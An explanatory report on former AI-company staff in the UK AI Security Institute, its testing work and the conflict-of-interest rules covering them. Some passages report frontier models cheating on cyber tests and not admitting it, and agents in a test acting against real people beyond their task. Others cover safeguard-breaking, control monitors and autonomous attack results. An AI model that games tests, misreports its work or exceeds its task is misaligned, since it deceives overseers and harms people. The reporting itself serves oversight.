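# AI company staff in the UK AI Security Institute and Downing Street

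## What is the AI Security Institute, and who joined it from AI companies?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. It tests advanced AI models, often before their public release, and studies the harm they could do. The models come from frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of AISI's senior staff came from these companies too. The best known are Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung. Irving came from Google DeepMind and rose to chief scientist. Leung came from OpenAI, became chief technology officer and also advised the Prime Minister on AI for a little over a year. Both stepped back from their full-time posts in 2026 but stayed connected to the institute.

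### From taskforce to institute

The government set up the organisation in mid-2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, described the results in a progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024). Nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, then turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a longer-lived body with a wider mission. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, so older papers about the AI Safety Institute concern the same organisation.

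By February 2024 the staff had begun testing models before their developers released them. Hogarth's plan for the tests had four parts. Testers would measure how much a model helps an attacker with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and how it affects individuals and society. They would check whether a model acting largely on its own could copy itself, deceive people or build a stronger model. They would also attack the developers' safeguards to see how well they held. The AI Security Institute says it now also researches alignment (whether a model reliably behaves as its makers intend) and control (how to keep a model in check even when it does not). It has more than £15 million to give to outside researchers, and it publishes testing software that anyone can use.

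AISI's work includes advising ministers. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, Prime Minister since that summer, asked AISI to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). AISI is also drafting international standards for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027.

In February 2024 Hogarth counted 23 technical researchers at the institute and hoped for 50 to 60 by the end of that year. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave in October as minister for AI, put the number of technical experts at over a hundred. Before the upheavals of 2026, the AI Security Institute gave its budget as £66 million a year, plus priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. An additional £120 million followed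 in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say how many years that money covers, so it can't be added to the annual figure.

AISI is not a regulator. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and that giving it that power would take legislation. Its access to models depends on agreements like the one at Bletchley. In the autumn of 2026, the White House asked AI companies to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and it took 17 days to restore access. Burnham left the arrangement unchanged when he spoke at the end of November. He asked the companies to be open and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

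AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when Burnham broke DSIT up. *Machinery of Government changes*, a government fact sheet of 22 July, moved responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates other government departments. Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) said AISI would move to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two documents are consistent because the new Office includes both Number 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office.

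The confusion comes from another new ministry, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, whose name appears on AI documents from September 2026 onwards. Much of the science brief moved there, but AISI did not. The ministry's name probably appears because the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works in both that department and AISI's. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons letter dated 4 September, was addressed to him at both, and both departments are named on his October speech. AISI's website added to the confusion, because at the end of November its footer still listed DSIT, which had been abolished, as the parent department.

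### Geoffrey Irving

Irving is a computer scientist who came to AI from computational physics and geometry. LawZero's short biography, *Geoffrey Irving*, lists work at the film studios Pixar and Weta Digital and screen credits on *Ratatouille* and *WALL•E*. He then joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research teams, where he co-led a project that trained neural networks to prove theorems. At OpenAI he ran the Reflection Team, which worked on the alignment of language models and on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work. At DeepMind he led the Scalable Alignment Team, which Hogarth described as the company's AGI-focused safety team. He had therefore held senior jobs at two of the companies whose models AISI tests, though people usually call him a DeepMind recruit.

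His best-known idea is debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems cleverer than their supervisors. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. The hope is that the judge can recognise a flaw that one system points out in the other's argument, even if the judge could never have found it alone.

Hogarth recalled a candidate telling him in July 2023, when the Taskforce was new, "I don’t know if you’ll ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving". Five months later, Irving had agreed to join. Accounts of when he joined can differ because he started work months after agreeing to come. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he left DeepMind to join in December 2023 and officially started in April 2024, after spending the months between on family travel and some mathematics. Hogarth announced the hire in early February 2024.

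Irving joined as one of three Research Directors. The other two, Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield, were academics, though Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, had collaborated with DeepMind since it was a small start-up. In his first few days, Irving had to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made around a second international summit in May 2024.

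At first, most of Irving's technical work was on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for things like nuclear plants. Irving says his technical advising was initially split roughly 80% on safety cases and 20% on everything else, from the statistics of model tests to forecasts of where AI was heading. By the end, he had gone from specialist to general scientific adviser, with 20% of this work on alignment and 80% spread over most of AISI's research teams. These figures are his own rough estimates and exclude the policy meetings he also attended throughout.

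The Safety Case Team that AISI started soon after his arrival similarly split into several teams. Irving says this is because risks at different stages need different work. Developers already have defences against people who want a model's help with biological weapons, so AISI's researchers can try to break those defences. When AISI began working on how to control AI systems that might resist their operators, no developer had any defence in place, so the researchers had to simulate defences, with one team defending and another attacking. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed defences of this kind, in the form of monitors. Irving says alignment is even harder to define.

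Irving later became Chief Scientist. In May 2026 he announced that he would leave for family reasons and move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he planned to found a nonprofit for alignment research. He did not go back to a company. He still thought governments had a critical part to play, and he said he would stay on at AISI as an adviser.

### Jade Leung

Leung is chief technology officer, but her background is in policy. She helped to found the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then based at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and was its Head of Research and Partnerships. She was later Governance Lead at OpenAI, where she worked on how a company and the outside world should manage the technology and did not build models. The publications on her GovAI profile, *Jade Leung*, also focus on policy. One argues that society needs to manage the risks of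 frontier models before they cause harm. Another is about testing models for capabilities that could pose extreme risks, which is close to what AISI does.

She joined in October 2023, a few weeks before the Taskforce became an institute and about half a year before Irving started. As chief technology officer, she helped build the institute's technical research and work programme. By February 2024, Hogarth was citing her and the three Research Directors to attract applicants.

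In *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), dated 15 August, the government said that Leung would divide her time between Number 10 and AISI. She answered to both Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, as Markson (2025) noted in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. Both men left those posts before she left hers. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle within weeks, and Burnham replaced Starmer the following summer.

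Her predecessor was Matt Clifford, a venture capitalist who had written the government's plan for making Britain an AI power. He left at the end of July 2025 for personal reasons, and took a job at Anthropic in 2026. Her brief, like his, was largely about growth. She was to help the country benefit from AI as well as prepare for its effects. When she stepped down, Narayan credited her with a deal on AI between Britain and Ukraine and with setting up AI Growth Zones, areas the government has picked for data centres. For about thirteen months, she was both a technical head of the body that tests the labs' models and the Prime Minister's adviser on making the most of them.

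Leung left both full-time posts at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), published on 23 September, gave personal circumstances as the reason. She became Vice-Chair of AISI and Security Advisor to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, a policy research centre. The notice did not specify the hours, pay or reporting line for the two government roles.

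The AI Taskforce in her new title is a different body from the one she joined in 2023. Burnham created the new one in July 2026 to run the government's overall AI strategy and to spread the use of AI through public services. Lord Vallance, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, chairs it and reports directly to the Prime Minister. The unit itself answers to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, the country's most senior civil servant. It sits in the same Office as AISI, but AISI does the model testing.

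The Cabinet Office promised a new AI adviser "in due course". A month later Burnham was still looking, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which relayed a Guardian report. He wanted someone to advise on frontier AI and its use in public services, and to prepare for its effect on jobs, particularly those of new graduates. No name seems to have been made public since, and the post was probably still empty at the start of December.

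### Advisers who kept their company jobs

Irving and Leung left their companies before they went to work for the government, but Raia Hadsell apparently kept her job as a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind when DSIT made her one of its "AI ambassadors" in November 2025. Hadsell describes the ambassador role on her website as helping British collaboration on frontier AI and championing responsible science. The Guardian's *From Nvidia to OpenAI, Silicon Valley Woos Westminster*, published that December, still listed her as holding the DeepMind job. This is decent evidence that she held both roles at once, though a published statement of terms would be stronger.

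Some ambassadors came from outside the AI labs. Tom Blomfield, appointed alongside Hadsell, founded the online bank Monzo and is a partner at Y Combinator, the start-up programme that Sam Altman ran before he led OpenAI. Simon Johnson is an academic. MIT's *AI to power national renewal* (2025) describes his task as getting public services and businesses to adopt AI while spreading the benefits widely. Ambassadors of this sort promote AI and give advice, and the descriptions of Hadsell's and Johnson's roles don't include testing models or running AISI.

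An earlier case involved a more senior figure, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and was running it at the time. *Investor Clifford, Google DeepMind's Hassabis to advise UK on AI* (Hersey, 2025) reported that Hassabis was also advising the government when Clifford became its unpaid AI Opportunities Adviser in January 2025.

Less is known about staff below the top posts. The AI Security Institute says its technical staff come from industry, academic and nonprofit labs, but it gives no breakdown, and "industry" includes far more than three or four frontier companies. In its first months, the institute openly sought people with frontier AI experience, and its main performance measure was the team's total years of that experience. Hogarth reported that the total rose from 150 to 168 between November 2023 and January 2024. The total covers people from both companies and universities,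 so it doesn't show how many came from the frontier companies.

### The directors

None of AISI's directors came from a frontier lab. The first, Oliver Ilott, was a civil servant who moved up in 2025 to oversee AI across DSIT. Adam Beaumont replaced him that autumn as interim director. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and had worked in government since 2007. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* read the choice as a sign that AISI's focus on national security would last, which fits its change of name earlier that year.

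Beaumont returned to GCHQ in the summer of 2026. His successor, Henry de Zoete, had advised the government on AI, technology and investment for years and helped set up AISI, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. He had also founded a consumer start-up, Look After My Bills, which went through Y Combinator in 2018. He is therefore a technology entrepreneur, but with a rather different background from someone who has run a research team at OpenAI. Nate Burnikell, who joined with him as chief strategy officer, had spent the previous decade in government departments. By the end of November, the two had signed AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as joint directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

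The former lab staff therefore held the senior scientific and technical posts, under directors from the civil service, intelligence and politics, and a chair, Hogarth, who was a technology investor. In August 2026 the government chose Ilott, AISI's first director, to lead the new AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Leung advises the taskforce on security.

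## What does experience in an AI company add to government oversight?

There are three arguments for giving senior technical posts to people from AI companies: they know how to test models, they can judge what companies say about their models, and they can turn technical findings into policy. All three are harder to prove than they look, because there is plenty of public evidence about what AISI has achieved as an organisation but much less about what its former lab staff contributed.

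### Pay and recruitment

AISI can't match what the companies pay. Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Many of them gave up packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests a few years of public work rather than a career. A short stay probably makes the pay cut easier to accept, but it also means AISI has to keep replacing people.

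The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays more for its top scientific job than for its director. Its *Chief Research Officer* advertisement of June 2026 offered £230,000 to £240,000, while its *Director AISI* advertisement offered £100,000 to £162,500 for the person who would lead AISI jointly with the chief research officer. Candidates for the research job did not need to have worked at a lab, but they did need a record of original work in frontier AI, enough standing to deal directly with the labs, and the independence of a public institution.

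AISI also needed an exemption from the usual hiring rules. The civil service normally has to recruit through fair and open competition, which is slow, while sought-after AI researchers expect to go from application to first day in about a week. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, describes the exemption in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024 DSIT argued to the Commission that AISI had to set up quickly and needed skills it couldn't find across government. The Commission let AISI hire a small number of specialists without open competition, provided that the jobs were of an agreed type and candidates had technical and behavioural interviews. It later raised the limit on numbers, and it publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts.

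For technical jobs, the AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality, and it adds a "technical talent allowance" to their base salary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that it has brought top technical people into government despite the lower pay. But DSIT argued to the Commission for hiring from outside government, which includes universities as well as companies.

### Irving's reasons for joining

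Irving's 2024 essay *Why I joined AISI* gives two main reasons for the move. First, he thought safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI, and every existing technique still had important theoretical or experimental hurdles to clear before anyone could rely on it. Second, he thought most people at the labs meant well, but the market constantly pushed them to put speed ahead of caution, and governments could help them coordinate on something safer. He told Billy Perrigo of TIME that year that even labs that wanted to put safety first could not easily do so.

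His other reason for choosing AISI was that he could make more difference there. Safety teams everywhere were short of people, but technical work close to policy had an even greater shortage, especially of senior researchers. He asked a lot of people for advice, and all but one told him to choose AISI. He also described the move as a relief. Safety work inside a lab tends to speed up AI progress in general, and although he thought the tradeoff was often worth making, it made him uneasy from day to day.

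Irving wrote that essay partly to recruit others, so it is bound to show AISI in a good light, but it does explain why someone with his options would take the job. His 2026 leaving essay, *Reflections on AISI*, is more useful evidence because he admits a mistake in it. When he left DeepMind, he assumed that most of the safety research he cared about had to happen inside the companies, and that he was giving it up to advise on policy. He came to think that independent researchers could do far more of it than he had realised.

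### Testing models

Testing a model well takes some skill, because a clumsy test makes the model look weaker than it is. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives an example from late 2024. The best software that outsiders had built around a model, to let it use tools and break a job into steps, raised average success on a set of programming tasks by almost 40% compared with a minimal set-up. Anyone who tested only the minimal set-up would have seriously underestimated what people could do with the model. Developers work on this problem all the time, so it is reasonable to expect their former staff to be good at it. Irving advised AISI's teams on this problem.

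Models can also make themselves look better than they are. That July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI had tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber security tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. The scores alone would have misled a tester.

DSIT (2026) said in its last annual report that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. AISI had already given the same figure in December 2025, so the number is probably higher by now. Some of this work tests safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Testers try to get the help anyway, by hand and with automated tools, and then tell the company what worked. AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. In spring 2026, its team took about six hours to get hacking advice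 from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

Despite that record, some safeguards are much stronger than others. Of two models released six months apart, one took AISI's experts 40 times as much effort to defeat as the other for some kinds of harmful request. The companies also seem to act on the results. Baroness Lloyd, then a technology minister, told the House of Lords in January 2026 that industry was using AISI's findings to strengthen its safeguards (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The head of AISI's safeguard-testing team has described companies fixing problems and reporting back. Both speak for the government, but companies probably wouldn't keep handing over models if the tests were no use to them.

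AISI can clearly test models, but it is less clear that it needed people from AI companies to do so. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks safeguards, was 25 in May 2026 and had joined AISI after Harvard instead of taking a tech job in San Francisco. Testing already made up most of AISI's technical work when Irving started, and he worked mainly on safety cases. Leung was there before him, but her background was in policy. Some of the tests also depend on knowledge that has little to do with AI companies. In chemistry and biology, for instance, AISI compares models with PhD holders in those subjects on two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each.

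Expertise did not prevent a serious accident either. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The testers had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Several other organisations had similar accidents, so the failing was not unique to government.

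### Judging what companies say

Companies make claims about their models that outsiders can't easily check. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but kept it from the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The announcement was both a safety warning and good publicity for a very capable product. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing, and it published its assessment six days after the announcement.

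The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* largely confirmed what Anthropic had said. In one kind of test, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had been able to complete before April 2025. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

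The simulated network had no defenders and lacked many of the security tools a real company would have, and Mythos was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, poorly protected systems by itself once inside the network, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial site, though it got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never really reached the industrial part.

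In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, the independent software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought AISI's analysis supported Anthropic's claims. The results were soon out of date. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that by May a newer version of Mythos had completed all of AISI's attack simulations. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

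This is strong evidence that a government body can quickly check a company's claim and say where it stops being true. It is weaker evidence for hiring from labs, because the main skill involved was cyber security, which the British state already had at GCHQ, and AISI could check the claim by running the model and observing its behaviour. Experience inside a company should matter more for claims that can't be tested this way, such as an assurance that training removed a dangerous behaviour from a model. There is no public example of AISI's former lab staff showing that such an assurance was false, though they may have done so privately, since AISI keeps much of its research confidential.

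### Turning findings into policy

Irving's work on the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments is the clearest example of a former lab researcher shaping policy. In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks setting thresholds above which they would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The promises are voluntary, as a supporter acknowledged in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

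Precise wording matters in a text about thresholds because a company can easily keep a promise if nobody can measure whether it has broken it. The timing also supports the argument for lab experience, since Irving had officially been at AISI for only a few weeks and must have been drawing mostly on what he had learned earlier. But this is his own account, and he doesn't say which words he changed or what would have gone wrong without him.

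Careful wording did not get every company to follow through. The companies were supposed to publish their frameworks before a summit in France in early 2025. That December, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, listed twelve companies with published policies, only ten of which were among the original 16. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates were not on the list.

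AISI's findings reach policymakers in other ways too. It shares evidence on the most serious risks with the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre, and Irving says the Mythos results got wide attention in the British and other governments. He adds that much of the influence happens out of public view, which is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. Leung visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year. Her visit may have helped, but several other countries had set up similar bodies by then, so Australia might well have done so anyway.

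### What else explains AISI's results

In May 2024, during AISI's first year, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) commended the "impressive and growing team" AISI had recruited from leading developers and academic institutions. Research Professional News reported that the MPs wanted the next government to keep empowering AISI to hire the staff it needed.

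The same MPs worried that AISI couldn't access unreleased models. They cited a Politico report from April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had allowed testing before release, while Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not. Leung had come from OpenAI six months earlier, so hiring from a company evidently did not guarantee access to its models. DSIT says AISI has since secured access agreements with the major developers.

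Nobody can say how much of AISI's success is due to staff from AI companies. Much of its expertise came from universities and from intelligence agencies such as GCHQ. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to get about $10 million in 2026, and AISI's regular annual budget is roughly nine times that. A body with so much more to spend would probably produce more whoever it hired. No institute with similar funding has tried to do the job without people from AI companies, so there is nothing to compare AISI with.

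Inside knowledge also has limits. AISI's researchers are not told how companies train their top models, according to The Star, but AISI itself claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both could be true if the companies describe their methods only in general terms, though it isn't clear which details they withhold. Irving accepts that some research is easiest inside a company, such as work that needs full-scale training runs or complete access to the inner workings of the newest models.

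Former staff's knowledge of their old employers also goes out of date. When AISI tested Mythos, Irving had been out of DeepMind for more than two years and Leung out of OpenAI for longer. Neither is known to have worked at Anthropic, which made the model. Skill at running experiments will last much longer, but AISI can only keep up with the labs' current methods if the companies tell it more or it keeps hiring their people.

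## What do the conflict-of-interest rules require?

People who move from an AI company into government may still own shares in it or want to work there again. Britain has several sets of rules for this, and which rules apply depends on how the government recruited the person. Most AISI staff are civil servants, so civil service rules cover how they join and what they do after they leave. Hogarth and Clifford were "ministerial direct appointees", meaning a minister personally picked them for a role outside the normal civil service. They agreed individual terms with DSIT instead.

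### Joining

Other bodies besides AISI can hire some people without open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten kinds of exception, including temporary appointments, highly specialist skills and secondments (loans of staff from another employer). Departments can usually make temporary appointments themselves, which the Commission audits afterwards. But the Commission must approve an appointment in advance if it is at director level (Pay Band 2 of the Senior Civil Service) or above, or if it pays a director's salary.

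AISI's exemption lets it get approval for a group of hires before it has chosen them, and report their names later, instead of seeking approval for each person. The Civil Service Commission calls these "class approvals". The Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI hires, most of them from the six months to September 2025. Their jobs ranged from software engineer to head of testing, head of alignment and chief information security officer. All 15 were temporary 24-month appointments. The list omits names that the Commission redacted for confidentiality, so the real number may be higher.

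These rules are meant to make hiring fair, and they do little about conflicts of interest. None of the ten exceptions depends on whether a candidate owns shares in an AI company. The list of 15 doesn't give previous employers, so we can't tell from it how many people came from frontier labs. But the 24-month contracts matter for conflicts, because someone on a short contract has to think about the next job almost from the start.

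### Hogarth's investments

Direct appointees follow a code of conduct for board members of public bodies. They have to declare any private interest, their own or a close relative's, that conflicts or might appear to conflict with their public duties. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* shows how this rule was applied to AISI's chair, who was an investor when he took the job in June 2023.

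Four of his holdings fell directly within the work of the 2023 Taskforce: Anthropic, the image-generation company Stability AI, the AI safety start-up Conjecture, and Lakera, which protects AI systems from attack. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British company that helps organisations use AI, although DSIT did not count it as a conflict. He kept the Stability AI shares but arranged not to profit personally from them. The declaration doesn't explain that arrangement or why he didn't sell. He may have kept the shares because shares in private companies can be hard to sell.

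DSIT fixed the sale price at what his shares were worth when he became chair, so that he could not profit from anything that happened afterwards. This was sensible because the chair would learn about unreleased models and help to shape the government's approach to the companies that made them. Without the rule, he could have gained by taking longer to sell.

Anthropic was reportedly worth about $4 billion in early 2023 and possibly $900 billion in 2026, or 225 times as much. On those figures, a $10,000 stake in 2023 would have grown to $2.25 million. That is only a rough guide, because Anthropic issued new shares each time it raised money, which diluted earlier investors' stakes. If dilution had halved the stake, it would be worth about $1.1 million. DSIT did not publish the size of Hogarth's holding or the date he sold it. Under the price rule, he gave up any gain up to the sale, and by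 selling he gave up any later gain. The gain went to whoever bought the shares, and the declaration doesn't name the buyers.

Hogarth also had to recuse himself, but on fairly narrow terms. In his public role, he had to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. He remained a general partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, where he had to stay out of decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within AISI's scope. Small, passive stakes held through a fund were exempt. He also agreed not to pass on non-public information to his outside interests.

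The published terms don't mention staying out of decisions about which models to test or what to publish about them. That mattered less once he had sold the shares, but the arrangement relied heavily on DSIT's judgement of which companies were in scope. Outsiders could not check that judgement until DSIT published the declaration in October 2024, sixteen months after he became chair.

### Other advisers' interests

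When Clifford became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in January 2025, he had about forty direct shareholdings, according to DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*. They included stakes in Helsing, which makes AI for the military, and the San Francisco Compute Company, which sells computing power. The only shares DSIT required him to try to sell were those in Faculty, for no more than they were worth when he signed the agreement. This cap was slightly stricter than Hogarth's fixed price, which would also protect the seller if the shares fell.

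DSIT barred him from making new investments in AI or computing, changing the size of his other AI-related holdings without permission, or taking part in any public purchasing decision. For ten weeks after the job ended, he also had to stay out of investment decisions at Entrepreneur First, the venture capital firm he co-founded. The published terms did not limit which company he could work for afterwards. In them, DSIT said it did not expect his roles at AISI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk science, to conflict with the new one.

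How much the public can see depends on the body. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2025) lists Clifford's other roles, but ARIA keeps its board members' personal shareholdings private. DSIT published his holdings by name.

No similar declaration by Leung or Irving appears to be public. This is not evidence that either of them kept shares in a former employer, or that nobody checked. DSIT published Hogarth's and Clifford's declarations because they were direct appointees, and other staff may well declare their interests privately.

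### Leaving for another job

The *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* cover the jobs that civil servants take after leaving government. They are meant to stop officials from treating a company leniently in the hope of working there, or from using government contacts and secrets to help a new employer. They are also meant to stop companies from learning about their rivals by hiring someone who has seen the rivals' confidential information, while still letting officials take jobs outside government. The rules are much stricter for the most senior officials.

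| Grade | How long the rules last | When the person must apply | Who decides | What the government publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretaries and directors general (SCS3) | Two years | For every new job | The Prime Minister, on the Civil Service Commission's advice | Usually the Commission's advice |
| Directors (SCS2) and deputy directors (SCS1) | Two years | Only if the job meets one of seven tests | The person's department | A summary of the decision |
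| Everyone below | Normally one year | Only if the job meets one of the same seven tests | The person's department | Normally nothing |

SCS stands for Senior Civil Service. Special advisers, who are political appointees, follow similar rules depending on their seniority, but they must always apply, and the head of their department decides.

The seven tests include whether the person has had any official dealings with the new employer in the last two years, and whether they have had any access to its competitors' commercially sensitive information. An AISI tester who wants to join a frontier lab will probably meet at least one. Testing a lab's model is an official dealing with that lab, and testing its rivals' models can reveal their commercially sensitive information.

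A department can approve the move, delay it for up to two years after the person's last day, or attach conditions. The usual condition is a ban on lobbying, which means contacting the government to influence a decision for the new employer's benefit. Asking officials for a meeting counts as lobbying, but accepting an invitation from them does not. Permanent secretaries normally wait at least three months before starting a new job, and the top grades normally face a two-year lobbying ban. The government sometimes pays people while they wait.

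According to the Cabinet Office's guidance on the rules, former officials should not normally work in a sector for which they had regulatory or commercial responsibility. But the guidance treats a return to a former profession as a reason for leniency. At AISI, a researcher who came from a lab and goes back to one may therefore get easier terms than a career civil servant who joins one, even though the researcher probably has closer ties to the industry. Neither the rules nor the guidance sets a fine for breaches, though the Commission publishes breaches in the cases it handles.

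The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments advised on the most senior moves until it closed in 2025. Its *Advice letter* on Lord Booth-Smith, a former Downing Street chief of staff who joined Anthropic, noted that he had not been directly responsible for contracts. It also noted that Number 10 oversaw AI policy and that he had attended a meeting between the Prime Minister and the heads of AI companies in May 2023. The Civil Service Commission took over the committee's work on civil servants and special advisers in October 2025. This changed little for most AISI staff, because their own department still decides on their moves.

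### Two moves to Anthropic

Two DSIT officials joined Anthropic in 2025 on very different terms. Daisy McGregor, deputy director for international AI policy, left DSIT on 28 February and started in Anthropic's external affairs team in London on 18 March. DSIT told her not to engage with the British government for three months after her last day, which covered about her first ten weeks at Anthropic. For a year she also could not lobby for policies that would particularly benefit Anthropic, or seek government business that would give it an unfair advantage.

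The exceptions were broad. She could build and maintain relationships with the government, share Anthropic's research, and work with officials where the company's interests aligned with the government's. She could also work on every part of an agreement that the government and Anthropic had signed in the month she left, including ideas for further projects. After the three months, she still could not ask for special favours, but the conditions allowed much of the normal work of an external affairs job.

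James Lowe, DSIT's head of AI engineering, left on 1 December and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day. DSIT told him to stay out of commercial discussions involving Anthropic while he was in government, not to use privileged information, and, for two years, to check the rules before taking any other job. It imposed no waiting period and no ban on contact or lobbying. This is understandable for an engineer, who is less likely to lobby ministers. But an engineer may know as many secrets as a policy official, and only Lowe's duty of confidentiality protected them.

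Neither record lists the person's post as being at AISI, so these cases show how DSIT treated people moving to a frontier lab but don't show what happens when AISI's testers leave.

The conditions don't seem to closely match how sensitive the new job is. In the same year, DSIT imposed a two-year lobbying ban on a deputy director who became head of communications at the charity One Small Thing. That was twice as long as McGregor's ban, and DSIT did not publish its reasons for either ban. Imran Shafi, DSIT's director of AI policy, got a one-year ban when he left for the data-centre company Nscale.

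DSIT's 2025 records list six leavers, and DSIT (2026) lists four more for January to March 2026. None of the ten is identified as AISI staff. The four in the 2026 records went to the Tony Blair Institute, two technology services companies and English cricket's governing body, and none joined a frontier lab. Irving and Leung stepped back later in 2026, so these records would not include them.

AISI staff may still have gone to labs, because DSIT's tables cover only directors, deputy directors and people of equivalent standing. That leaves out most junior researchers and engineers. It isn't clear whether a research engineer on a director's salary counts as equivalent to a director. AISI also moved out of DSIT in July 2026, so anyone who has left AISI since then would probably appear in the Cabinet Office's records instead.

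A lobbying ban makes little sense for someone whose new employer has seconded them to the government. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reported that the Tony Blair Institute hired a senior official who led the government's AI programme, then lent that person straight back to DSIT to do the same job. openDemocracy called this a potential loophole.

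### Matt Clifford and Anthropic

Clifford's case tested how the rules apply to someone who takes a company job while still holding a public one. He had chaired ARIA since 2022 and stayed on as chair when he stopped advising the Prime Minister at the end of July 2025.

On 31 July 2026, officials learned that he planned to join Anthropic. The science minister told Parliament in a letter that officials considered whether he could do both jobs and agreed conditions with him in August (McDonald, 2026). He would stay out of ARIA decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and could not use information from ARIA to help the company.

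Anthropic announced on 2 September that it had appointed Clifford managing director of international affairs, in charge of its work with governments outside North America. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reported that he said people everywhere should have "real agency" over how AI is built and used, and that Anthropic took this seriously.

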